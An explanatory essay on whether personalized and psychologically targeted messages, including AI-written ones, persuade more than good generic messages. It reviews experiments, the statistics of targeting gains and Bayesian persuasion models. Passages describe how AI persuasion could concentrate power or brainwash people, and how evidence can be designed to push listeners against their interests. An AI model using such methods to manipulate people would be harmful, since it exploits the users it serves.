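# Do personalization and psychological targeting raise the ceiling on persuasion?

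## Personalization, targeting and the idea of a ceiling

Personalized persuasion means changing a message to fit what the sender knows about the recipient. Political campaigns, advertisers and health services have long done this for broad groups. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now make it easy to write a separate message for every reader. How much personalization adds to a message written well for everybody is disputed.

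Suppose a city wants more residents to buy an annual bus pass. It could send everyone the same text, or vary the text with the reader:

- Generic: "Buses now run every ten minutes until midnight, and a year's pass costs less than two months of parking."
- For an extravert: "Half your street is already on board. Get your pass and join us at Friday's launch party."
- For a parent worried about money: "Children ride free on a parent's annual pass. A family of four saves about $900 a year."

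The extravert's text differs from the generic one mostly in tone, while the parent's text adds a fact that childless readers have no use for. Both are examples of personalization, or tailoring. In politics and advertising, tailoring based on data about individuals or small groups is usually called microtargeting. Psychological targeting relies on traits such as personality, which people may report in a questionnaire or algorithms may infer from their behaviour. Public worry about it dates largely from the 2016 US presidential election, when the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data to target political advertisements. A user model is whatever a persuader uses to predict a person's traits, beliefs or reactions. It can range from one line in a voter file to a chatbot's memory of several years of conversation.

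### Whom to address and what to say

Data about people can help a sender choose whom to address as well as what to say. The city could send its generic text only to people who live near a bus stop. If half the city's residents live near one, and the text raises interest by 10 points among them and not at all among the rest, then skipping the rest doubles the average effect of each text from 5 points to 10, even though nobody receives a personalized message. A high success rate for "targeted" advertising can therefore come entirely from the choice of audience. To measure what personalization adds, a researcher has to hold the audience fixed and change only the message.

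Public health researchers define targeting and related terms slightly differently. *Strategies for Effective Public Health Communication in a Complex Information Environment* uses "segmentation" for dividing an audience into groups and "targeting" for designing communications around a group's shared beliefs or characteristics. *Preventing the Obesity Epidemic by Second Generation Tailored Health Communication* uses "targeting" for communication aimed at subgroups and "tailoring" for communication aimed at specific individuals, with "personalization" as one of three tailoring mechanisms, alongside feedback and content matching. Most writers on AI persuasion use "tailoring" and "personalization" as synonyms.

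Personalization can help the city only if different texts work best on different residents. Some residents are easier to persuade than others whatever the text, but that difference gives the city no reason to write more than one. Variation in which text works best is called response heterogeneity, and a simple formula links it to the largest gain a persuader could hope for.

### Three comparisons, one of which measures the gain

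Experimenters estimate a message's persuasive effect by randomly assigning people to read it or not, then subtracting the average attitude of those who did not read it from the average of those who did. With personalized messages, they can choose which comparison group's average to subtract.

Comparing personalized messages with no message shows whether they persuade at all, but it doesn't separate the effect of personalization from the effect of having any decent argument. Comparing them with mismatched messages, which are tailored to a different kind of person, shows whether the fit makes a difference. But a mismatched message may do worse than an ordinary one, since an appeal aimed at young women may irritate a retired man, and the comparison then overstates the benefit of personalization. Only a comparison with a good generic message, written to persuade as many people as possible without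 information about any of them, measures the gain from personalization.

One experiment contains all three. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had the language model GPT-4 write short political messages tailored to the demographic and political details that participants had just supplied. Other participants got a message tailored to the wrong details, GPT-4's best message for a general audience, or no persuasive message. The differences below are in percentage points of support.

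| Personalized messages compared with | NATO support | Average of four issues |
|---|---|---|
| No message | +5.62 | +4.83 |
| Mismatched messages | +4.66 | +1.71 |
| Generic messages | −2.75 | −1.37 |

Whether personalization appears to work depends heavily on what personalized messages are compared with. On NATO, the top two rows alone suggest that microtargeting works well, but the bottom row shows that the campaign would have done better by not using the personal data. Averaged across the four issues, the differences between personalized messages and both mismatched and generic ones were small enough to be due to chance, so the averages do not show that personalization does harm.

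The gain from personalization and the penalty for false personalization can also appear in separate experiments. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed people charity appeals in the form of social media posts. Some posts were fitted to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, some were generic, and some were fitted to a different profile. One of the two studies found the gain, and the other found the penalty.

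The quality of the generic message matters a great deal, because any message looks strong next to a weak one. Caffier and colleagues made the comparison fair by giving the writers of generic posts the same instructions as everyone else, minus the lines about the audience. They also mention an experiment by White and colleagues (2024), in which personalized chatbot conversations raised more for charity than non-personalized conversations on an unrelated topic. The difference could have come from the personalization or from the fundraising appeal itself. The political scientist Ben Tappin and colleagues set a harder test, which MIT News described in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. They first tested many video advertisements on more than 23,000 people, then compared targeted advertisements with the single best performer and with one drawn at random.

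Many experiments on AI persuasion don't compare personalized messages with generic ones. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly personalized its messages. Findings about how persuasive AI is overall therefore provide little evidence about what personalization contributes.

Studies also differ in what they count as persuasion. Some ask people how convincing a message was, some measure their attitudes before and after, and some track what they do with money. These measures can disagree, so a high rating for a personalized message is weak evidence that it changed anyone's mind. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments in which changes to a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality altered trust and empathy without consistently changing donations.

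### Personality traits and units of measurement

Much work on psychological targeting uses the Big Five, a standard description of personality along five dimensions. Openness covers creativity and willingness to entertain new ideas, conscientiousness covers self-control and diligence, and extraversion covers boldness and sociability. Agreeableness covers kindness and cooperation, and neuroticism is the tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions. Each is a continuous scale on which most people score somewhere near the middle, so "extravert" and "introvert" name the two ends of a range and describe few people precisely. A bus-pass text written for a pronounced extravert will only loosely fit most of the residents listed as extraverts in a database.

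Researchers report their results in several units.

| Unit | Meaning | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points on a 0 to 100 attitude scale | Difference between two group averages | 56 with the message − 50 without = 6 points |
| Standardized difference, *d* | That difference divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread | 6 ÷ 30 = 0.2 |
| Correlation, *r* | How closely two quantities move together, from −1 to 1; its square is the share of variation they have in common | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, or 9% |
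| Odds ratio | Odds of an outcome in one group divided by the odds in another | 20 buyers in 100 against 16 in 100: (20 ÷ 80) ÷ (16 ÷ 84) = 1.31 |
| 95% confidence interval | The estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, a standard error being the typical size of the chance error | 6 ± 1.96 × 1.5 = 3.1 to 8.9 |

An effect of 6 points is an average. Everyone may have moved by 6 points, or one person in ten by 60, so it does not mean that 6% of people changed sides. Odds ratios look larger than the more familiar ratio of percentages, which in the bus-pass example is 20 ÷ 16, or 1.25. Psychologists conventionally call a *d* of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but a small effect on millions of voters can decide a close election.

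The confidence interval deserves the most attention, because many estimates of the personalization gain lie near zero. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true value. An interval that includes zero means that the data are consistent with no gain, but it does not show that there is none. For the four-issue average, Hackenburg and Margetts estimate the gain at −1.37 points, with a *P* value of 0.226, the probability of a difference at least that large if the true difference were zero. Working backwards from these figures gives an interval of roughly −3.6 to +0.8 points. This result is hard to reconcile with a gain of several points from this kind of personalization, but it is compatible with a gain of half a point.

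### Two meanings of "raising the ceiling"

The ceiling on persuasion is the largest effect that any available message could have on a given person or audience. The claim that personalization raises this ceiling can mean two things.

Personalization may bring a persuader closer to a fixed maximum. Suppose a 200-word text can move Anna and Ben by at most 12 points each, but each needs a different text, and the best single text for both moves each by 9. A persuader who knows them well can pick the right text for each and gain 3 points per person. A better user model adds nothing after that, because both have already moved as far as they can. On this view, personalization closes the gap between a generic message and the maximum, so it adds less as generic messages improve.

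The other possibility is that knowing a person raises the maximum. Anna's limit of 12 points applies to 200-word texts. A chatbot that has talked with her for a year might move her by 20 points, by answering the exact doubt that holds her back or drawing on trust that no leaflet has. In this case the user model makes new messages possible as well as helping to select among existing ones, and the gain could keep growing as the model improves.

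Writers often switch between the two meanings of "ceiling". An article from Bocconi University on single AI-written messages refers to knowing "the ceiling", then adds that the limits may shift with tailoring or with conversation over time. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) notes that influential theories of communication imply "hard psychological limits to human persuadability", which would be a strict maximum. If those theories are right, AI persuaders should show diminishing returns whatever they know about their listeners.

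The top of a measuring scale can also look like either kind of limit. Someone who already rates a policy 95 out of 100 can rise by only 5 points. Hackenburg and Margetts found that messages had almost no effect on support for renewable energy, but their participants' support was extremely high to begin with, so the result is very weak evidence about how persuadable people are.

### What is at stake

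How much personalization adds to persuasion affects how much social power a very capable AI, or whoever controls it, could acquire by talking to people. If it adds little, the most persuasive messages can go to everybody, and rivals and journalists can read, copy and answer them. If it adds a lot, and adds more as models of the user improve, the advantage goes to those who hold the most intimate data. Each message may then have only one reader, which would make it hard for critics to see and rebut.

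Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI shifted political attitudes by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1). This advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human message lengths and writing speeds, and persuasion closely tracked the number of checkable claims per conversation. One explanation they offer is that making more claims increases the chance that people encounter the arguments they are most receptive to. If so, making many claims can partly substitute for tailoring arguments to a model of the user.

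The most worried writers expect much more from AI that knows its listeners. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that a personalized agent that gets to know someone over years could be used to shape all of that person's opinions, and that much more powerful models could in effect brainwash many people on behalf of an unscrupulous leader. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares superhuman persuasion to an adult talking a child into something against the child's interest, and gives the example of an AI winning over a dictator. Average effects on survey participants are a poor guide when only one listener matters. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues more modestly that a moderate edge is enough once a company reaches almost a billion people through its chat interface, an argument that would hold even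 if personalization added nothing.

The optimists doubt there is much left to gain. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor suggest that human persuaders are already close to the limit, and predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. The debaters' defeat is evidence against the first claim but not the prediction, because people give up nothing by changing a survey answer, and even the donation experiment that Hackenburg and colleagues also ran put only a £1 bonus at stake. The forum post *Levels of superpersuasion* accepts that AI might match history's most charismatic leaders, and do so for each listener separately, but doubts that going from about 100 profiles to true individualization would make much difference. It also argues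 that intelligence cannot make up for a narrow channel of communication, so an AI may never get enough data from a person to model them closely, or send them enough words to control them.

The two sides disagree most about what happens over time. In the debaters' experiment, the persuasive conversations with AI and human persuaders lasted a median of 14 minutes. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An optimist can take this as a sign that opinions drift back, but Amodei's agent would keep talking to people after the first conversation.

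## How much a targeter can gain from differences between people

Three residents of the city with the bus passes are enough to show where a personalization gain comes from. The city has one text about the price of the pass and another about late-night buses. The numbers show how many points each text would add to each resident's interest.

| | Price text | Late-bus text | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
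| Carla | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Dev | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Edith | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Average | 6 | 5 | 6.67 |

The best generic campaign sends everyone the price text and raises interest by 6 points on average. A city that knew the whole table would send Dev the late-bus text instead, and the average would rise to 6.67. The gain of 0.67 points comes entirely from Dev. Edith is the easiest of the three to persuade, but she adds nothing to the gain because the generic campaign already sends her the text that works best on her.

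In general, message *k* moves person *i* by the message's average effect plus a personal deviation:

effect(*i*, *k*) = average(*k*) + deviation(*i*, *k*)

Gain = average over people of each person's largest effect − largest average(*k*)

Some of a person's deviation may be the same for every message, like Edith's general readiness to be persuaded. That part adds the same amount to both terms of the subtraction, so it cancels out. The rest is response heterogeneity, and *s* below is its standard deviation.

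### Equally good messages

If *K* messages all have the same average effect, a generic campaign can use any of them, and the gain from targeting depends only on the deviations. If these are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation *s*, the highest of a person's *K* deviations is, on average, *s* × *m*(*K*), where *m*(2) = 0.56, *m*(5) = 1.16 and *m*(10) = 1.54. A sender who knew every deviation exactly would gain this much on average by sending each person the message that works best on them.

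Real senders have to predict the deviations. Let *r* be the correlation between predicted and true deviations. When *r* is low, a sensible forecast for each person stays close to the average, and the forecasts as a group have a standard deviation of only *r* × *s*. The sender picks the message with the highest forecast for each person, so the gain is

*r* × *s* × *m*(*K*)

With *s* set at 3 points, the gains in points are:

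| Number of messages | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 4.6 |

Doubling the accuracy of the user model doubles the gain, but only until *r* reaches its maximum of 1. After that, a sender can gain more only by finding messages that divide people more sharply or by writing more messages. The returns from writing more soon diminish. Going from ten messages to a hundred raises the gain by about 63%, since *m*(100) is 2.51. The hundred messages also have to differ in substance. Ten rewordings of the price text would appeal to the same residents, so their deviations would be far from independent.

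### When one message is better on average

Messages are rarely equally good. Suppose that text A beats text B by *D* points on average, and that the sender's forecasts of the difference between the two texts vary from person to person with standard deviation *v*. The sender uses A by default and switches to B only for people whose forecast favours B. Averaging the forecast benefit over those people, and counting zero for everyone else, gives

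Gain = *v* × φ(*D*/*v*) − *D* × Φ(−*D*/*v*)

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point, and Φ is the share of the curve's area to the left of that point. Φ(−*D*/*v*) is the share of people who get B.

| A's average lead, *D* | Spread of forecasts, *v* | Share who get B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 0.40 points |
| 1 | 1 | 16% | 0.08 points |
| 1 | 3 | 37% | 0.76 points |

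When forecasts vary little, a one-point lead for A cuts the gain from 0.40 to 0.08. A strong generic message is already the best choice for most people, so the sender has fewer people to switch to B. Each switch also gains less, because B first has to make up A's lead. Personalization adds much only if people's reactions differ by more than the messages' average quality does, as in the bottom row.

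These figures assume that the sender gives weak forecasts little weight. A sender who acts on pure noise sends text B to half the audience and loses *D* ÷ 2, or half a point when *D* is 1. Bad targeting can therefore do worse than a generic message, even if no reader minds being targeted.

### What researchers can observe

Nobody can fill in the table for Carla, Dev and Edith from data, because we can't observe how a person who saw one message would have reacted to the other one instead. Coppock (2019), in a draft of *Persuasion in Parallel*, illustrates the problem with two versions of a Thanksgiving dinner. In one, a progressive reader's uncle comes and argues for a border wall, and in the other he stays away. With the uncle there, the reader's support for other border security spending is 25 out of 100 instead of 20, and liking for the uncle is 8 instead of 90. Those differences are the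 uncle's effects, but nobody can measure them because only one of the dinners takes place. Showing Dev both texts in turn doesn't help much, because the first may change how he reacts to the second.

A user model that predicts which messages people will like may pick the wrong ones for persuading them. In the Thanksgiving example, the reader came to loathe the uncle but still moved 5 points toward his view on spending.

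A randomized experiment measures a message's average effect and the spread of answers among people who saw it and people who did not. From the two spreads alone, researchers can only say that the standard deviation of individual effects lies between the difference and the sum of the two groups' standard deviations. If both groups have a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard deviation of individual effects could be anywhere from 0, if the message moved everyone equally, to 60, if it turned the strongest supporters into the strongest opponents and vice versa. Neither extreme is plausible, but researchers cannot rule either out from the data without further assumptions.

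Comparing groups gives a more useful lower bound. If a message moves Democrats and Republicans by different amounts, individuals must differ at least that much. But a small gap between the parties only limits what a sender can gain by knowing people's party. Members of the same party may react very differently for reasons that no survey measured. Group comparisons therefore measure *r* × *s* for one user model, but do not measure *s* itself.

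Estimating how much a message's effect differs between even two groups takes many participants. If answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, an experiment on 1,000 people estimates a message's average effect with a standard error of 1.9 points, and the difference between its effects on two equal-sized groups with a standard error of 3.8. Reducing the standard error of that difference to 1 point takes 14,400 people. Small studies of many subgroups will therefore find large differences by chance, and a researcher who picks each subgroup's best message and measures its success on the same data will overstate the gain. Choosing messages with one sample and testing them on another avoids this problem.

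### How differently people react

Coppock (2021), in a later draft of *Persuasion in Parallel*, argues that people with opposed views respond to the same information in the same direction and by about the same amount. In the strong form of this hypothesis, information has exactly the same effect on everyone, so the personalization gain would be zero. Coppock regards the strong form as easy to refute and defends it only as an approximation. The weak form is that information does not backfire by moving some people towards a position and others away from it. Coppock finds no backlash in any of the book's experiments. A targeter can gain even without backlash. Both texts moved Carla, Dev and Edith in the same direction, and the city could still gain by sending Dev a different one.

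One of the experiments used a newspaper article in which the Republican senator Rand Paul argued for a flat income tax. Some participants read the article, and all then rated the policy from 1 to 7. Among 860 online workers, the article raised support by 1.13 points for Republicans and 0.54 for Democrats. Among 518 policy professionals, the effects were 0.52 and 0.29. Coppock calls these effects qualitatively similar, and all four are in the same direction. Still, the online Republicans moved about twice as far as the online Democrats, though given the reported standard errors, the gap between them could be anywhere from roughly 0.1 to 1.1 points. The article was one of five in a study by Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, which found an average shift of about half a point and limited differences by party.

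Republicans were easier to move in the flat-tax result, so a sender would do better to address them. That is no reason to write Democrats a different article unless another one would work better on them. In Coppock's example, a message moves Democrats by 3 points and Republicans by 5, a difference he considers rarely important in politics. If a second message had the opposite pattern, sending either one to everyone would move two equal-sized parties by an average of 4 points, while sending each party the message that suits it would achieve 5. A campaign would value that 25% increase. But if both messages moved Republicans more, there might be nothing to gain from sending the parties different ones.

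Comparing several messages on one topic is therefore more informative. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, tested ten well-known arguments for climate action on 13,544 Americans. Six shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none of the ten increased donations to environmental causes. The persuasiveness of those six varied little across party lines. Some theories behind such messages predict that particular arguments will suit particular audiences, so this is fairly direct evidence that knowing someone's party helps a targeter little on this topic.

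Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, found a similar result for candidates. In 29 weeks of the 2016 presidential campaign, they showed new samples of Americans either current campaign advertisements or a placebo advertisement for car insurance. The 59 experiments covered 49 political advertisements and 34,000 people. On average, an advertisement moved a candidate's favourability by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points. The effect on voting intentions differed by about 1 percentage point between Democrats and Republicans, with a standard error just as large.

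Coppock excludes group cues, which are messages that tell people who supports a policy, from the parallel hypothesis. Learning that Republicans in Congress back a bill usually raises support among Republican voters and lowers it among Democrats, so a targeter could gain by mentioning the endorsement only to Republicans. In *Conversation Among Critics*, by Coppock, Mutz and colleagues (2023), the political scientists John Sides and Eunji Kim question how many real political messages come without such cues. Another critic, Jamie Druckman, points out that the book studies general messages and doesn't explore several types of targeted message. Both objections limit what the book can show about targeting, but they apply less to the study of the 2016 campaign, which tested real advertisements from candidates, parties and outside groups.

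Messages for the same cause can differ a great deal in overall quality. *What's at stake in political messaging?* (Hewitt, 2022) concludes from large survey experiments on several elections and policies that one campaign message may be many times as effective as another. It also reports mixed results for moral reframing, which means arguing for a policy in terms of the audience's own moral values. *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* (Stafford) reanalyzes data from an experiment with personality-matched advertisements and finds that the differences between advertisements were much larger than the difference that personalization made.

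A large spread in quality between messages helps a campaign that shows everyone the same one, because it can pick the best message for everybody just as a targeter picks the best for each person. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck estimate that effects on voting intentions had a standard deviation of 2 points across their experiments, although their data are just about consistent with no real variation. If ten advertisements did differ by that much, the best would beat the average one by 1.54 × 2, or about 3 points, and a campaign could find it without any personal data. Campaigns increasingly look for their best advertisement. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments in which 51 American campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people.

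### Tests against the best single message

In 2022, Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg, Luke Hewitt, Adam Berinsky and David Rand tested targeted video advertisements against the single best performer. MIT News reports that the advertisements concerned two policies, an immigration bill called the US Citizenship Act of 2021 and a universal basic income. The researchers used participants' answers from the first phase to train a machine-learning model to predict which advertisement would work best on whom. They then tested the model's choices on more than 5,000 new participants in a second phase.

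Targeting by a single characteristic, such as party affiliation, was up to 70% more effective than showing everyone the best single advertisement. This is the most favourable evidence for targeting among the studies discussed here, and the best single advertisement is the right baseline. People could still be reacting in much the same way, because 70% of a small effect is small. If the best advertisement moved support by 2 points, targeting would add up to 1.4 points. The benefit varied substantially between the two policies, and it was smaller still in another experiment on a less common type of campaign.

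The researchers also varied how much the model knew about each participant, from one characteristic to four. Adding ideology, age or moral values brought no further benefit. This may be partly because a second, weaker trait adds little. When two traits are unrelated, the squares of their correlations with people's reactions add up. If one trait predicts reactions with a correlation of 0.30 and another with 0.10, using both gives √(0.09 + 0.01), or 0.32, and raises the gain by only about 5%. Learning from several traits is also harder, because four traits with two values each divide the participants into 16 groups, and the model has to estimate how every advertisement works in each. At this sample size, four ordinary survey questions were no more useful than one, but the result doesn't rule out a larger gain from much richer data.

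It is easier for targeting to outperform random advertisements than the single best advertisement. Jacobs-Harukawa (2021), in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, trained a model on reactions to five advertisements attacking Joe Biden, then compared the model's choices with random assignment. If the five differed in average effect with a standard deviation of 2 points, showing everyone the best one would beat random assignment by about 2.3 points. Any campaign could get that gain by testing the advertisements, but a comparison with random assignment counts it as a benefit of targeting.

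In a British experiment, a generic message clearly outperformed messages tailored to individuals. Sorace, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Nano-targeting or mass appeal, what makes persuasive climate communications?*, built climate messages from seven interchangeable parts: two kinds of introduction and policies for five areas such as transport and buildings. People in a representative sample chose between pairs of random combinations. The researchers combined the most popular version of each part into the generic message, and used the same data to train a model that assembled a message for each individual in a new sample. Support for net zero policies was 42% in the control group and 52% among those who saw the generic message. The individual messages did better only among people who already favoured climate action.

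The parts allowed thousands of combinations, so a shortage of messages cannot explain the result. More likely, the model's predictions were weak or the broad message was too strong to beat. People's choices between pairs of messages may also be a poor guide to what persuades them, for the reason the Thanksgiving uncle example illustrates. Sorace and colleagues did find that the model had some predictive power. Messages it predicted people would dislike lowered support, and by more than the messages it predicted they would like raised it. Opponents of a policy could exploit this by showing each voter the version that voter would dislike most.

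Experimental results may not carry over to real campaigns, because researchers choose their own advertisements and can survey everyone who sees them. *Quantifying the persuasive impact of ad-targeting* (Tappin, 2024) described a simulation based on differences between subgroups in hundreds of experiments with advertisements that American campaigns had paid for. Tappin and coauthors estimated that targeting is likely to have a small effect in practice, and perhaps a negligible one given how campaigns currently work. Rand told MIT News that political campaigns also lack the feedback that commercial advertisers have. A company can keep improving its model by tracking who bought its product, but a campaign rarely finds out whose mind it changed or how they voted.

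## What knowing a listener's beliefs is worth in Bayesian persuasion

The formulas for the gain from targeting start from how far each message would move each person, and they put no limit on how large those effects can be. Economists' model of Bayesian persuasion does. In this model, a sender chooses what evidence a listener will see. The listener knows what the sender wants and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The model can be used to calculate the most that any sender could achieve with a given listener, and how much of that depends on knowing who the listener is.

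### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduced the model with the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor and the judge both start from a 30% chance of guilt, and the judge convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but must by law report the full results.

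Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With one that always uncovers the truth, she convicts 30% of defendants. The prosecutor can get more convictions with a deliberately imprecise investigation, which incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. The judge knows how the investigation works, so an incriminating report leaves her exactly 50% sure of guilt, which is just enough for her to convict. She therefore convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, although she knows that 70 of the 100 are innocent.

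No investigation could do better, because a Bayesian listener's beliefs have to average out to her prior, the belief she started with. Here she ends up 50% sure in 60% of cases and certain of innocence in the other 40%, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Evidence that makes her more suspicious of some defendants must make her less suspicious of others. Since every conviction needs a belief of at least 0.5, a conviction rate above 0.6 would push the average above 0.3. For any threshold *t* above the prior *p*:

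Highest possible conviction rate = *p* ÷ *t*

Kamenica and Gentzkow also give a graphical method that works for more complicated payoffs. It plots the sender's payoff against the listener's belief and draws the concave envelope, the line a string would follow if stretched tightly over the top of the graph. The envelope's height at the prior is the highest expected payoff the sender can achieve. In the judge example, the graph jumps from 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.5. The envelope rises in a straight line from the origin to the top of this jump, so its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.6. This line meets the graph at beliefs of 0 and 0.5, the two beliefs that the best investigation produces.

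### Two kinds of judge

Now suppose that half of all judges convict when they believe the probability of guilt is at least 0.5, and the other half only when they believe it is at least 0.75. A prosecutor who knows which judge has the case can design the investigation for that judge. The lenient judges then convict 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 60% of defendants and the strict ones 0.3 ÷ 0.75 = 40%, for an average of 50%.

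A prosecutor who doesn't know which kind of judge will hear the case has to use the same investigation for both. The one designed for lenient judges incriminates 60% of defendants, but only half the judges convict on it, so the conviction rate is 30%. The one designed for strict judges incriminates 40%, and every judge convicts on it. No compromise beats 40%, because the graph now steps up to 0.5 at a belief of 0.5 and to 1 at a belief of 0.75, and the string passes above the first step on its way to the top of the second. Knowing the judge therefore raises the average conviction rate by 10 percentage points, from 40% to 50%.

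This is the personalization gain, and its size depends on the mix of judges.

| Share of lenient judges | Conviction rate if the prosecutor knows the judge | Conviction rate if not | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 45% | 40% | 5 points |
| 50% | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| 67% | 53% | 40% | 13 points |
| 90% | 58% | 54% | 4 points |

Knowing a judge's beliefs is worth most to the prosecutor when two thirds of the judges are lenient, because the two generic investigations then do equally well. When 90% are lenient, the prosecutor loses little by ignoring the strict ones.

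Once the prosecutor knows a judge's threshold, learning more about her doesn't help. A strict judge who shares the 30% prior will convict at most 40% of defendants, however well the prosecutor understands her. In this model, knowing the listener lets the persuader reach a fixed maximum but doesn't raise it.

The prosecutor only needs to know how many times likelier the incriminating report must be for a guilty defendant than for an innocent one before the judge will convict, not the judge's prior and threshold separately. The lenient judge needs a ratio of 7 to 3 and the strict judge 7 to 1. A judge who convicts at 0.5 but starts from a prior of only 12.5% also needs 7 to 1, so the same investigation works on her as on the strict judge. If the decision is simple, then, a very simple model of the user can be perfect.

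The prosecutor's gain leaves the listener worse off. A lenient judge decides 90% of cases correctly when she gets the investigation designed for strict judges, but only 70% when she gets the one designed for her, which is no better than if she had acquitted everyone without looking at any evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow find the same pattern in a model of a firm that controls what a customer can learn from a product trial. The trial that is best for the firm leaves buyers only just willing to buy, and the firm takes the entire benefit of the purchase.

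Their method extends to many listeners if the sender writes to each one separately and each cares only about their own decision, which corresponds closely to personalized messaging. It also works if the sender makes one public announcement to all, which corresponds closely to generic messaging. The method fails when listeners receive private messages and also care about what the others do, as bidders in an auction may.

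### Asking listeners about themselves

The prosecutor could not learn how much evidence each judge wants by asking, because a lenient judge would benefit from lying. By claiming to be strict, she gets the better investigation and makes the right decision 90% of the time instead of 70%. Every judge would therefore claim to be strict, and the conviction rate would stay at 40%.

Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues (2017), in *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*, study the general version of this problem. Their sender can ask listeners to report their type and vary the evidence with the answer. When the listener chooses between two actions and the payoffs are linear in the unknown fact, the sender gains nothing by asking, because a single experiment whose results everyone sees can achieve the same outcome. The same holds for any payoffs if the unknown fact has only two possible values,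 as in the trial. So the prosecutor can gain the 10 points only by learning the judge's threshold in some other way, for example from her past verdicts.

One of their applications is a government that censors the media to win support. Under fairly general assumptions about how readers' views are distributed, the government does best by banning every outlet more critical than some cutoff and permitting the rest. It would do no better by sending each reader a separate recommendation based on the views that reader reports.

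Asking can help the sender when listeners have three or more actions to choose from. In an example from Kolotilin and colleagues, a sender cares only about how often listeners take the highest of three actions. One type of listener would also like help choosing between the two lower ones. The sender offers that help, but also recommends the highest action slightly more often than this listener would like. The listener accepts the offer, which reveals their type. Asking can also help when there are only two actions, if payoffs are not linear and the unknown fact has at least three possible values. These exceptions matter in practice because a shopper or a voter often has more than two options. But the sender has to give the listener something useful in exchange for the personal information, so the sender gains less than if it had obtained the same information without giving anything in return.

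### Senders who have to guess

The prosecutor who faced an unknown judge still knew that half the judges were lenient. In *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion*, Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2021) study how a sender should act without knowing even how common each type of listener is. They define regret as the difference between what the sender would achieve with and without knowing the listener's preferences, and look for the plan that minimizes regret against the worst possible listener. Their listener, like the judge, can only say yes or no.

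A sender who knows how the listener ranks the possible facts (for example, that a judge would rather convict the guilty than the innocent) can keep regret to at most 1/*e*, or about 37 percentage points, however many possible facts there are. To do this, the sender varies the strength of the evidence at random. If the prior probability of guilt is 0.3, an incriminating report then leaves the judge between 30% and 82% sure of guilt.

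A prosecutor this cautious would get the lenient judges to convict 23% of defendants and the strict ones 3%, an average of 13%. An investigation that fully revealed the truth would lead to 30%. A prosecutor who knew from a survey that half the judges were of each kind could reach 40% without knowing anything about any particular judge. Identifying the judge would add another 10 points, for a total of 50%. In this example, statistics about the population help the prosecutor at least as much as data about individuals.

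A sender who doesn't know the listener's ranking is much worse off. With two possible facts the regret is 50 points, and with *n* it is at least 1 − 2/√*n*, or 80 points when *n* is 100. Suppose a travel company sells a mystery holiday to one of 100 destinations. A customer dreams of visiting one of them, would find 90 slightly disappointing, and couldn't bear the other nine. A company that knows her tastes can truthfully rule out those nine whenever the destination is not among them. The small chance of her dream destination then persuades her to book, which happens about 91% of the time. A company that doesn't know her tastes can rarely rule out all nine while keeping the dream destination possible. Knowledge of a listener is therefore worth most when people want different things, and much less when they want the same thing but set different thresholds.

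Small errors about a judge's threshold can also make persuasion fail completely. The best investigation raises her belief in guilt only to the threshold for conviction, so if she actually convicts at 0.51, an investigation designed for 0.50 never secures a conviction. A prosecutor who knows only that the threshold lies between 0.49 and 0.51 can avoid this by designing for 0.51. This secures a conviction rate of 58.8%, at most 2.4 percentage points less than he would achieve if he knew the exact threshold.

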